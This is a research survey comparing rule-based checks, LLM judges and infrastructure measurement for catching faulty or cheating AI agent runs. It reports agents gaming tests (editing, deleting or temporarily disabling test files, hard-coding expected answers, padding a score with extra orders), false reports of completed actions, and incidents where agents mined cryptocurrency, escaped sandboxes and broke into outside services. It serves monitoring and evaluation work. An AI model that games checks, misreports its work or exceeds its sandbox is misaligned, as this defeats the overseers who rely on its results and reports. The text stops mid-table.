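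A language model can also write the check before the run begins. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave a model the task and the initial state, but no solution, and had it write a program to test the result. Where the database and the transcript both contain evidence about a requirement, the program has to use the database, because an agent can claim it canceled a booking when it didn't. On tau2-bench, the programs agreed well with the official verdicts (Cohen's kappa was 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

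That result is probably better than an operator could expect in practice. The model also received the task author's note on what each task was meant to test, which a real customer would not supply. Most of the attempts it graded were artificial, such as a run with its last database change removed. On Terminal-Bench, a set of harder command-line tasks, kappa was only 0.47, and the programs accepted 45% of the reference solutions. Most of their errors were rejections of correct work, so an operator relying on them would spend much of the review time on runs that had succeeded.

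## How do hard-coded checks and LLM judges compare on the same runs?

Hard-coded checks beat LLM judges on some sets of runs and lose to them on others. In the fairest comparisons, both methods evaluate the same runs, and the researchers know for certain which faults are present, either because they planted them or because no honest run could have passed the test.

### Six planted faults

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk in which a fixed script plays the agent and handles refund requests correctly. The script looks up the customer, order and refund policy, and checks whether the order qualifies. It then issues the refund or escalates the case to a person, and replies to the customer. To make a faulty run, Mohammadi changed one step and replayed the run so the later tool outputs matched the change. The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults.

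The hard-coded check applies eight rules to the tool calls and their outputs. One rule flags any refund without an earlier passing eligibility check. The judge is Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, used in two setups. The reply-only judge reads the request and the final reply. The step judge reads every step and is told to compare each one with the refund procedure.

| Planted fault | Flagged by the eight rules | Flagged by the reply-only judge | Flagged by the step judge |
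|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order twice and never reads the refund policy | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Issues a refund without checking eligibility | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 50% | 18% |
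| All faulty runs | 67% | 61% | 86% |
| Clean runs (false alarms) | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The step judge did best overall, but the table overstates how well both the rules and the reply-only judge perform. The scripted agent is designed to obey every rule, so the rules could not have raised a false alarm on a clean run. The rules also match four of the faults exactly, which is easier to achieve when the same person designs the rules and the faults.

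### Paired discrimination

The problem with the reply-only judge's 61% recall is that the judge might have flagged the same runs without the fault. Mohammadi therefore compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no originals, and 0 if it flags both at the same rate, regardless of its recall.

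In 50 runs, the agent issued a refund without an eligibility check. The judges also evaluated the clean originals of 34 of these runs. The reply-only judge flagged 23 of the 34 originals. Skipping the check does not change the reply, so this judge received the same text for the faulty version of each run and flagged the same 23. Its paired discrimination is therefore 23/34 − 23/34 = 0. The step judge flagged all 34 faulty runs and none of the originals, so its paired discrimination is 34/34 − 0/34 = 1.

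The judge flagged 23 of the 34 clean refunds but only 10 of the 66 clean escalations. This fault can only occur in a refund, so the 74% recall in the table reflects the judge's tendency to flag refunds in general.

Mohammadi repeated the test with the same model on a newer version of the software that runs it. For the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge's recall fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. The judge had the same evidence in both runs, and its paired discrimination was zero each time. A more capable model would also score zero on average, because no judge can distinguish two identical inputs.

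The invented promises, by contrast, do appear in the reply. The reply-only judge has 50% recall on them but a paired discrimination of only 0.16, and the step judge scores 0.18. The step judge's score depends on one of Mohammadi's four invented promises. It flagged the one about an apology voucher all 8 times, but the other three only once in 42 runs.

In one missed run, the reply included a claim that the agent had canceled a subscription, although no tool output mentioned one. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. None of the eight rules checks the reply's text, so they missed this kind of fault every time. Running the rules and the step judge together would have caught 259 of the 300 faulty runs, only two more than the step judge alone.

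### What zero false alarms can establish

The step judge raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but the 95% interval for its false-positive rate extends up to 3.6%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 runs is (1 − 0.036)^100, or about 2.5%.

If 5% of 10,000 runs were faulty, the judge would catch about 429 of the 500 faulty runs and flag about 344 of the 9,500 good ones. That gives a precision of 429/773, or 0.55.

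Runs by a real agent suggest that this concern is justified. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B itself handle 60 refund requests. The rules and an outcome check flagged 13 of the runs, all because the agent stopped too early. In its rerun, the step judge flagged only 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops. All seven runs it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, which none of the planted early stops did.

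The step judge also flagged 4 of the other 47 runs (8.5%), each for a repeated call. That rate is well above the 3.6% limit from the clean scripted runs. The reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13 but flagged 18 of the 47. These counts are small, and the same model acted as both agent and judge. The labels were based partly on the rules, so the test can't measure the rules' accuracy.

### A ninth rule

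The eight rules missed every run in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the refund policy. To catch them, Mohammadi later wrote a ninth rule that requires the agent to make the same calls in the same order as the script. This rule caught all 50 and flagged no clean runs.

The new rule did much worse on the real agent's runs. It flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules and the outcome check had accepted. Of those 27, 25 escalated the case more than once, 17 escalated without an eligibility check and 2 looked up the customer twice, with some overlap. A looser version that allowed extra calls still flagged the 17 runs that escalated without an eligibility check.

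Those 17 runs may not have been wrong. The written procedure requires an eligibility check before the agent moves any money, and escalating a case doesn't move money. The ninth rule made one correct way of doing the job the only permitted way. Tests on clean scripted runs could not have revealed this, because the rule was copied from the script.

### Clinical errors in health records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied paired discrimination to agents that look up laboratory results and order drugs in a simulated health-record system. It has 416 runs with one planted error each, such as an order for the wrong patient or a dose ten times too high. Six open models judged these runs and the correct runs they came from, with different amounts of evidence. In the conditions below, all the judges were told to check each step.

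| What the judges read | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged by the error | Paired discrimination, answer changed by the error | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

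The system's responses helped the judges at least as much as the list of calls. A judge needs the patient's potassium level to decide whether a potassium order was appropriate, and only the response contains that number. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered paired discrimination by 0.18 for answers that misreported a clinical value. These errors were the hardest to detect, much as the step judge had trouble with invented promises at the support desk. MedGemma, a version of the general model Gemma with medical training, did worse than Gemma and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

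The benchmark's own hard-coded grader also failed in this study. It accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check, because it grades clinical orders by examining only the submitted order. An LLM judge that read the agent's steps at least had evidence that the check was missing. LLM judges combined with a stricter rule-based checker that had access to the full record detected 97% of the planted errors.

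### Cheating on programming tests

Support desks and hospitals have written procedures, which make it fairly easy to turn requirements into rules. Programming tasks are harder, because an agent can cheat inside the program it was asked to write. In one benchmark, three commercial coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI) tried to solve 154 contest problems and could read, edit or delete the test files. The researchers used three ways to detect cheating and compared them with human review:

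- **Hidden tests** run the finished program on inputs the agent never saw. A program that passes the visible tests by returning memorized answers should fail these.
- **Edit detection** reports whether the agent changed or deleted the test file.
- **LLM judges** read the problem and the finished program, but not the tests or the agent's actions.

Hidden tests did not separate cheating from honest failure very well. In 14 runs, the agent's program passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones, but the agent had cheated in only seven of them. The other seven programs were too slow, missed an unusual case or relied on a shortcut that did not always work. In three other runs, the agent cheated and its program still passed the hidden tests.

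The judges worked very well on clear cases. Across all problems, GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 cheating runs and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test, which expected 0 although the problem asked for positive integers. The agent had added special logic to pass that test. GPT-5 had not seen the test, so the logic could have looked like an ordinary mistake.

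Twelve cheating runs are too few for a precise comparison. A method that caught 10 of the 12 could have a true recall anywhere from about 55% to 95%. Most of the cheating occurred on nine ambiguous problems, some of which were nearly impossible to pass honestly. The researchers did not review every run that all three methods had cleared, so they may have missed some cheating.

Edit detection uses evidence that these judges never received. In one run, Gemini edited the test file after its first attempt failed, removing the time limit. Its finished program was correct, so the edit could not have been detected from the program alone.

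But in five other runs, Gemini deleted the test file after its program had passed. In one, its original plan included deleting the file at the end. The researchers called these deletions undesirable but did not count them as cheating, because they did not affect the result. A rule that treats any change to the test file as cheating would have wrongly flagged all five runs.

The result of a check can also depend on when it runs. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) describes three runs in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 disabled a failing test, ran the tests and restored the file in its next call. Ghosh found these edits only in a log of every tool call, which the agent could not alter.

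### When the judge beats the rules

Ghosh's main experiment gave coding agents short programming problems with altered tests. Either an expected answer had been changed or the tests contradicted each other, so any program that passed had cheated by fitting the tests instead of solving the problem. Ghosh compared detectors on 55 such cheats by Claude models and on 202 honest passes of the original problems.

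| Detector | Cheats caught (of 55) | Honest passes flagged (of 202) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 as judge, reading the full record | 55 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 as judge, reading only the agent's final report | 55 | 5 |
| Fixed rules applied to tool calls, files and network counters | 27 | 5 |

Ghosh had expected the rules to catch cheats that the judge missed. Most of the rules check for edited tests, added test files, interference with the harness or attempts to use the network. The agents had little need for any of these and usually added a branch to the program that returned the wrong answer the test required.

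One hard-coded check looks for values copied from the tests into the program. It works if the copied value is distinctive, but it misses a branch that returns 0, because zeros are common in ordinary code. It also misses a general rule that the agent has changed to fit the altered test. A reader who understands the program can see that the branch returning 0 has no basis in the problem, and the LLM judge evidently could too. In a separate test with 140 scripted cheats, the judge caught even those that encoded the copied values to hide them.

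The false alarms were similar for both methods, and most pointed to something real. All five flags from the rules were for attempts to use the network. The judge's flags included three programs that the agent had altered to fit a faulty test in the original problem set, as well as attempts to install a package.

A judge that reads only the final report depends on the agent disclosing its cheats when asked, which limits what the perfect result shows. At the end of each run, Ghosh asked the agent what it had changed, why, and what the user should know. In all 55 cases, the agent disclosed the special case, but Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 cheats in the text they wrote while working. Agents trained under different conditions might disclose less in their reports.

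Cheating is also harder for LLM judges to catch on larger tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), the source of Ghosh's tasks, tested two older judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, on short problems and on repairs to large software projects. The judges caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the short problems. On the large projects, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

One agent that fooled Opus 4 had been asked to stop a database tool from using outdated setting names. An altered test required the tool to prefer the outdated name, and the agent complied, explaining that this preserved compatibility with older code. That is a common and legitimate reason to keep old behavior, so the judge accepted it even though it contradicted the task. Newer judges would probably do better, but Ghosh's perfect score does not show how much better, because it comes from programs with a single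 function.

### An exploit that nobody had listed

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested rules and judges on one cheat they were set up to catch and one they weren't. The agent has to match customer orders with delivery records. Its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without citing the delivery records.

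Two rules, one for each of these cheats, caught all 14 runs in which an agent tried them and flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best judge in the study, caught 9 of the 14 in the main test and flagged 1 of the 35. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller judge, caught 13 cheating runs and flagged 20 honest failures with one prompt, but caught only 4 and flagged none with another.

The rules had an unfair advantage because Kezendirane used the same two definitions to label the runs. Their score shows that code can apply a known definition reliably, but not whether the definition covers all cheating.

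The unlisted cheat was to add extra orders. An agent that has completed two of four required orders scores 50%. If it adds two unrelated orders to the list and completes them, its score rises to 67% without any progress on the required work. Kezendirane scripted 25 runs of this kind and compared them with 25 honest runs that had the same number of unfinished orders.

The rules flagged none of the 25 cheating runs, as expected. Gemini also flagged none, although it had the full log and usually described the extra orders correctly. One of its prompts even defined manipulation as any action that raises the visible score without real progress. It treated the extra orders as a sign of an incomplete task and did not connect them with the higher score.

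With the full log, the small Llama judge flagged all 25 cheating runs and none of the honest ones. But its explanations all falsely described the agent as having removed required orders. The judge seems to have detected a change to the list but gotten its direction wrong. Its flags could still be useful as an alarm, but a reviewer who checked the stated reason would find that no required orders had been removed and might dismiss the flag.

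### What decides the result

Most of these outcomes depend on whether the judge receives evidence of the fault and whether someone can write a rule for the fault in advance.

| Fault | Does the evidence reach the judge? | Can someone write the rule in advance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund without an eligibility check, judge reads only the reply | No | Yes, the procedure requires the check | Rules win |
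| The same fault, judge reads every step | Yes | Yes | Both catch every case |
| Edited test file, judge reads only the program | No | Yes, but it also flags harmless deletions | Edit check wins |
| Special case in a short program | Yes | Only if the copied value is distinctive | Judge wins |
| Extra orders that raise a score | Yes | Only by someone who has thought of it | Rules and the best judge both fail |

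A judge has to see the evidence, but that is not always enough, as the extra orders show. Its instructions also matter. Mohammadi showed every step to one version of the judge but asked it only whether the reply was correct. On faults that left the reply unchanged, its paired discrimination was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it was told to check each step. Without those instructions, it still caught all 100 of the refunds that skipped the check or ignored the fee, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent never read the policy. Asking a judge to check each step without showing it the steps did not help.

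Sometimes the evidence isn't in the transcript, even if the judge reads all of it. In one of Ghosh's later runs, the kernel's network counter recorded two packets that the judge missed. They probably came from a package manager checking for updates. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. A language model that read only the transcript and the benchmark's result identified cheating with 36% accuracy. The paper's system, which also had records from the test infrastructure, was right in 96% of the runs on which it gave a verdict.

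An operator can test the first condition without running a judge, by planting a fault in a clean run and comparing the text that the judge would receive for each version. If the two texts are identical, the judge needs more evidence, because a better model or prompt cannot help. Testing the second condition requires real agent runs that people have already accepted, because a rule that fits a scripted run perfectly may still reject more than half of these real runs, as the ninth rule did.

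## What do hard-coded checks miss or wrongly flag?

A hard-coded check can give the wrong verdict even with a complete record of an agent's actions. Someone wrote its rule before the run to catch particular faults, so it can miss a fault they didn't think of or flag a harmless action that looks like one of the faults they had in mind.

### Harm made of permitted actions

Many rules list what an agent may do and flag everything else, so they can't detect harm done through listed actions. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a simulated airline customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. The agent looked up the customer's profile, which gave the membership as "regular", but then passed the case to a human colleague with a summary that called the customer a Gold member. Both tools were available to the agent and the database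 did not change, so the benchmark's check gave the run full marks. A colleague who trusted the summary might have paid compensation the customer wasn't owed.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, built a detector for unusual program behavior and warned that it would probably miss an intruder who used another person's account. AI agents also normally work through another person's account, that of their user. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), on finding unapproved agents on company computers, gives the example of an agent and an ordinary program that run the same script and connect to the network in the same pattern. They differ only in the remote service they contact, so a rule based on behavior alone must flag both or neither.

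One remedy is to add another fact to what the rule checks. The detector in that paper separates the pair by checking whether the remote address belongs to a language-model service.

A developer can also narrow the permitted set to what a single task requires. In *EnvOpt*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build training tasks for other agents, along with the grading checks. One task requires the agent to archive certain files and then delete the originals. An early check would have passed a run that also made an archive nobody had asked for. The revised check compares the whole file system with the expected result and permits only the required archiving and deletion.

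This works because the task names every file. In another airline run, the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209. The customer agreed to the price in ordinary conversation, so code could catch the overcharge only if something had first recorded that price as a number.

### Right result, wrong procedure

To estimate how often a state check passes a run that broke procedure, Cao and colleagues ran three agents on the airline and shop tasks of tau-bench, four times per task. They kept the benchmark's own verdict and added a second one from GPT-5, which read the company's policy, information about the correct solution and the full transcript. GPT-5 looked for six kinds of fault:

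- The agent broke the policy.
- It misstated the policy to the customer.
- Its claims about its actions didn't match its tool calls.
- It misreported data from the tools, such as a price.
- It ignored or misread the customer's wishes.
- It left a direct question unanswered.

| Agent | Successful airline runs with a fault | Successful shop runs with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 38% | 56% |
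| Mistral-Large-3 | 78% | 76% |

These figures rely on an LLM judge, GPT-5. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 faulted and agreed with it on 124 (95%). That is good evidence of its precision, but they don't report a similar review of the successes it cleared, so its recall is unknown. GPT-5 also graded its own runs and may have been lenient with them.

The agent broke the policy in what it did or offered in only 50 of the 131 runs. The rest had only other faults, such as a wrong price or a promised transfer that never happened. If only policy breaches count, the share of faulty airline successes falls to about 11% for GPT-5, 15% for Kimi and 29% for Mistral. The scoring treats all faults alike, so an agent that doesn't mention an exception fails just as one that cancels a ticket against the rules does.

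Newer agents still break procedural rules in runs where they reach the required outcome. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of medical patients, agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). In 164 of those 254, the agent lacked a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes most often, but it broke a rule in 36% of the runs where it did. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports violations in 83% of 58 perfect-scoring tau2-bench runs by the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the two studies count different things as violations, so their percentages aren't comparable.

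Code can also check the agent's procedure. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a GPT-5.6 agent that was asked to repair the software project Ansible and found the original developers' repair in the project's history. A fixed scan detected that the agent had opened this repair and that 78% of the names in the repair's code also appeared in the agent's version.

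*CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in regulated industries, uses fixed code to check the order of an agent's actions and whether the agent was authorized to take them. It uses a language model for questions of meaning. Code can show that a patient's consent was recorded before a disclosure, but usually not whether the patient understood what they were agreeing to.

### Right result, false report

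A check of the final state also misses what the agent said along the way. In one of the practice tasks that Huang and colleagues examined, an agent has to deliver audio clips by an approved route and report the delivery status truthfully. In two runs, the agent tried to send the clips to a download tray before it had permission, and the tool rejected the request. The agent apologized for the error in the first run, but in the second it told the user that it had delivered the clips to the tray.

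In both runs, the agent later got permission and delivered the clips to the right place, and both runs received full reward. The check covered the choice of clips, the delivery receipt and any unrelated changes, but not the conversation. This omission matters more in training than in ordinary monitoring, because the reward did not favor the honest reply. This single case doesn't show how common the problem is.

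Code could compare the agent's claims with the log of tool calls. For example, a text search could flag any message containing "delivered" that the agent sent before the first successful delivery. But it would also wrongly flag "I have not delivered the clips yet" and miss "The clips are waiting in your tray." A more reliable check has to identify what each message claims, which usually requires a language model. Cao and colleagues used this approach to test whether claims matched actions.

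### Fifty ways to be unusual: the history of false alarms

Rules can also be too strict, like the ninth rule for the support desk or a ban on deleting test files that also forbids harmless cleanup. In another airline run, the agent correctly refused to cancel or change a basic economy ticket and then offered the customer a new booking for $186. The customer accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could make the booking, and the run passed. If the agent had made the booking, the run would have failed even though the airline's policy allowed it, because the check rejected any change to the database.

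Security researchers have studied this problem since at least the 1990s through anomaly detection, which flags departures from recorded normal behavior. Forrest and colleagues recorded a program's system calls in normal use. For each call, they stored which calls came one step later, two steps later and so on, within a short window. The check is a fixed lookup, although its table is built from examples.

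Suppose the window covers four calls and the normal sequence is open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. If a later run has open instead of the second mmap, 4 of its 18 pairs are missing from the table, a mismatch of 22%.

In the main test, the researchers sent 112 varied messages through the mail program sendmail. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 pairs in the table, using a window of six. Almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program produced mismatches of 0.3% to 5.3%. The researchers reported no false-positive rate because they set no alarm threshold and added every mismatch from normal mail to the table. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) later added recordings of programs in live use.

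Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* then applied the base-rate argument to such detectors. In the example, the million daily log records make up 100,000 events of ten records each, and two of these events are intrusions. A detector with a recall of 0.7 and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 events would average 1.4 true alarms and one false alarm a day, so its precision would be 1.4/2.4, or 58%.

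Most of the anomaly detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Two methods that learned from system calls came close to an acceptable rate, but they were tested on only nine privileged programs.

Agents produce events much faster than the computers in Axelsson's example. The coding session Sysdig traced started 64 programs in 10 seconds. At that pace, 100 agents working eight hours a day would start about 18.4 million programs. A false-positive rate of one in 100,000 program starts would produce about 184 false alarms a day. If there were still two attacks a day, precision would be below 1%. Grouping the alarms from each run would help, but a run with 5,000 program starts would still have about a 5% chance of a false alarm, assuming independent errors.

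False alarms do less harm when the response to them is milder. In *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, Somayaji (2002) built a Linux extension that slows a program when its system calls look unusual, so a falsely flagged program is delayed but can still finish.

### Why normal behavior is hard to define for agents

Forrest and colleagues expected their method to work because most programs have fixed code that makes system calls at fixed places. An agent's harness is fixed code too, but the model decides which programs to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that repeated runs diverge early and differ more as they get longer.

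*Taxi* (2026) measured how similarly agents behave when they investigate possible security flaws in code. It counted each kind of action in a run and compared the counts between runs using cosine similarity, where 1 means identical proportions. Two different models investigating the same possible flaw scored 0.58, while one model investigating two different flaws scored 0.29, barely above the 0.23 for unrelated runs. A profile of an agent's normal behavior would therefore be a weak basis for alarms. The most unusual runs were also mostly harmless. The agent looked at test files and templates, and usually concluded correctly that the code was not used in production.

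A related problem is that existing security rules barely distinguish harmless agent sessions from malicious ones. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) applied an adapted set of Falco's default rules to both kinds of session. Every session triggered at least one rule, so recall and the false-positive rate were both 100%. Using the number of triggered rules as a score gave an AUROC of only about 0.57.

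| Rule | Harmless sessions flagged | Malicious sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| An untrusted program reads a sensitive file | 100% | 100% |
| A program creates a hidden file | 99.9% | 100% |
| An untrusted program starts a shell | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| A program connects to an unusual port | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| A program connects to an address reserved for examples | 0% | 2.7% |

The rule about unusual ports is somewhat informative, but if one session in 100 were malicious, only about 3% of its alarms would be genuine. The last rule raised no false alarms, but this is weak evidence about real attacks because a real attacker could not receive data at an address reserved for examples.

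Detectors trained on the same records had AUROCs 16 to 35 points higher than the default rules, so the measurements were more useful than the rules' performance suggests. The rules do worse because they were written for servers.

A profile of the task may work better than a profile of the agent, at least for routine work. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the usual workflow of tool calls from harmless runs and flags calls that come in the wrong order or don't fit together in meaning. This suits a support desk that handles the same kind of request all day, but it would be harder to use for a general coding agent, whose next task may need a workflow that nobody has recorded.

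### Rules about order

"No refund before an eligibility check" is a rule about the order of two events, so a list of permitted actions can't express it. Linear temporal logic can. It adds a few operators about time, including *always*, *eventually* and *until*, to the ordinary *and*, *or* and *not*. With the symbols "refund" and "check", the rule becomes:

((not refund) until check) or (always not refund)

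The second half allows runs with no refund and no check. A monitor starts with this formula and, after each step, rewrites it as what the rest of the run must satisfy:

- If neither event happens, the formula stays the same and the verdict remains open.
- If the check happens first, the formula becomes true and the run can no longer break the rule.
- If the refund happens first, the formula becomes false and the monitor reports a violation.

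A formula may not express everything its author meant. If it only requires an eligibility check before a refund, one check permits any number of refunds, including refunds for other orders. Requiring a check for each order takes separate symbols for each order. A monitor can also never report a violation of the rule "every valid invoice must eventually be paid" unless the rule includes a deadline, because an unpaid invoice could still be paid later.

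*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compared monitors of this kind with LLM judges, using logs from agents that delivered packages by truck, cooked meals and carried out science tasks in three simulated settings. The judges read a log and the rules in plain language. In TRAC, the alternative, a language model only labeled which symbols were true at each step, and fixed code applied the formulas.

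TRAC had the highest F1 score (an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low) in all three settings. Even with small labeling models, it matched or beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels did not reliably help, which suggests that they made errors in reasoning about order as well as in recognizing events.

The comparison favors TRAC in one respect, because the researchers took the correct answers from TRAC itself, run with perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labeling errors, while the judges also had to interpret the plain-language rules. The models were also older than those of late 2026, and the judges could not write code to help them.

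In a second experiment, the researchers generated artificial logs and asked LLM judges whether event A occurred and event B came later. Small models began to fail when about ten steps separated the events. The strongest models stayed accurate with gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but when the rule allowed 16 alternative sequences of events, their accuracy fell as the gap grew. A strong judge may therefore be accurate enough for the refund rule, though the fixed monitor would take less compute.

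Before the monitor can run, someone has to translate the rules into formulas and the events into symbols. For the truck setting, software converted existing rules written in a formal planning language. The researchers wrote the formulas for the other two settings by hand.

Fixed code can often translate events too, for example by labeling a call to the refund tool as a refund. But a person or language model has to judge whether an agent followed a rule such as "greet the customer warmly". The language models labeled 77% to 79% of the symbols correctly in the truck setting. In the other two settings they labeled 98% or 99% correctly, except for the smallest model, which scored 87% in the cooking setting. If a labeler overlooks an eligibility check, the monitor will wrongly report a violation when the agent issues the refund. Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts of "satisfied"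 and "violated" are always right, but the proof assumes perfect labels.

Temporal logic also would not have saved the ninth support-desk rule, because a formula would have enforced its mistaken requirement just as strictly.

### Upkeep

Rules go out of date when the software, the agent or the company's policy changes. Forrest and colleagues' tables of normal behavior were specific to a program's version and settings, and their method had no way to handle changes in that behavior, so an operator would have to record it again after an update. A table that updates itself avoids this work, but Axelsson warns that an attacker could gradually train such a system to accept an attack as normal.

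Lists of known attacks need frequent updates too. In a large American test of intrusion detectors that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates were much lower for attacks the developers had not seen before. Making a rule more general helps it catch new variations of an attack, but usually causes more false alarms.

Fixing a check that accepts too much can make it reject correct behavior. In one *EnvOpt* practice task, the agent must cancel a booking that the user has described ambiguously. The first check accepted a lucky guess, so the AI agent building the task added a requirement to ask the user for clarification. The new check accepted only requests that contained a question mark, so it would have rejected "Please tell me which booking you mean." A review caught this before training, and the builder removed the question mark rule but kept the requirement to ask.

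Thresholds need an owner because the acceptable number of false alarms depends on who receives them. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a security analyst's time, but a notice sent straight to the user interrupts someone who did nothing wrong. A threshold that suits the analyst may therefore be too sensitive for notices sent to users. The owner also needs to hear about changes elsewhere in the company. For example, if the refund department drops the eligibility check for small orders, the old rule will flag every small refund until someone changes it.

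## Which behaviors are caught reliably only by measurement?

Two behaviors meet a strict standard for needing measurement: connections that a script opens but that don't appear in its output, and changes that an agent reports but never made. A monitor can read the whole transcript and still miss either one. Several other behaviors probably meet the standard too, but nobody has published the comparison needed to confirm it. Network or system alerts exposed an agent's misbehavior in several real incidents, but these are limited evidence that measurement was necessary, because no LLM monitor is known to have been reading the runs at the time.

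### A three-part test

A behavior needs measurement if it meets three conditions:

1. It consists of an effect on a machine or network, such as a changed file or an upload. Flattering a user doesn't qualify, because no instrument can record it.
2. It can happen without leaving a reliable trace in what the judge reads. Repeating a command doesn't qualify, because the transcript contains every repetition.
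3. An instrument records it in a place where the agent can't change the record.

The doctored bibliography skill from Bühler and colleagues meets all three, because the system-call record showed a key upload that the transcript omitted.

The second condition depends on what the operator gives the judge. Even the full text of the script might not reveal the upload if the script fetched its instructions from the internet while running.

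A behavior can meet all three conditions and still be hard to catch reliably, because harmless runs may have the same effect. Coding agents, for example, routinely open outside connections to download software. The operator therefore also needs a rule that harmless runs seldom break. A good record doesn't guarantee such a rule, as the default Falco rules showed by flagging every harmless agent session.

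### ROME: cryptomining during training

ROME is a language model for agent tasks, mainly programming, from a team affiliated with Alibaba. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes an incident during reinforcement learning, when the model was running tools and code in what the team believed was a closed sandbox.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptomining, which uses a computer's processing power to earn cryptocurrency. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured network or an outside break-in.

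The violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall alert times with its records of the training episodes. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model called tools and ran code. The model's logs for those episodes contained the tool calls that had led to the traffic.

In the most serious episode, an agent opened a remote-access connection from a cloud server to an outside address. It had also diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. None of the task prompts asked for these actions, and the tasks didn't require them.

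The team says its first sign of trouble came from security equipment, not from training curves. Those curves mostly track how well the model does its tasks, which background mining may not affect. The firewall's rules were general ones for cloud servers, so they caught misbehavior that nobody on the team had thought to look for.

ROME's behavior clearly meets the first condition. It probably meets the third, since the cloud provider ran the firewall outside the sandbox. But it may fail the second, because the tool calls were in the model's logs. An LLM monitor reading those logs might have noticed the mining, possibly before the firewall did. Nobody is known to have tested a monitor on those runs. The team did use an LLM judge to filter training data, but they asked it whether a solution addressed the stated problem.

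The account also doesn't say how many alerts the firewall raised, how many matched an episode, or how many episodes involved misbehavior without an alert, so readers can't judge how well the firewall works as a detector. An agent that misused the processors without producing unusual traffic would probably have gone unnoticed. The matching times and logs are good evidence that the agent caused the traffic, but they don't establish why. The team says such behavior emerged as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

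### Incidents in 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security test in which agents had to break into simulated networks. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools. On July 28, 2026, its general security monitoring reported data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found that an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

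The alert had pointed to one machine. To find out what else had happened, AISI combined automated scanning of the transcripts from all 122 runs with expert review. This revealed 19 unauthorized actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The behavior had begun on July 25, three days before the alert.

Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that the Tor traffic looked odd because the agents already had legitimate internet access. If the agent had used its ordinary connection throughout, the same actions might never have set off an alarm. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation in real time. Such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behavior sooner.

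OpenAI had earlier warnings. In June and July 2026, it was testing whether its models could exploit security flaws, and it had tried to keep the agents off the internet. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. They got out through an internal service that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report lists three infrastructure alerts:

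| Date | What set off the alert | What followed |
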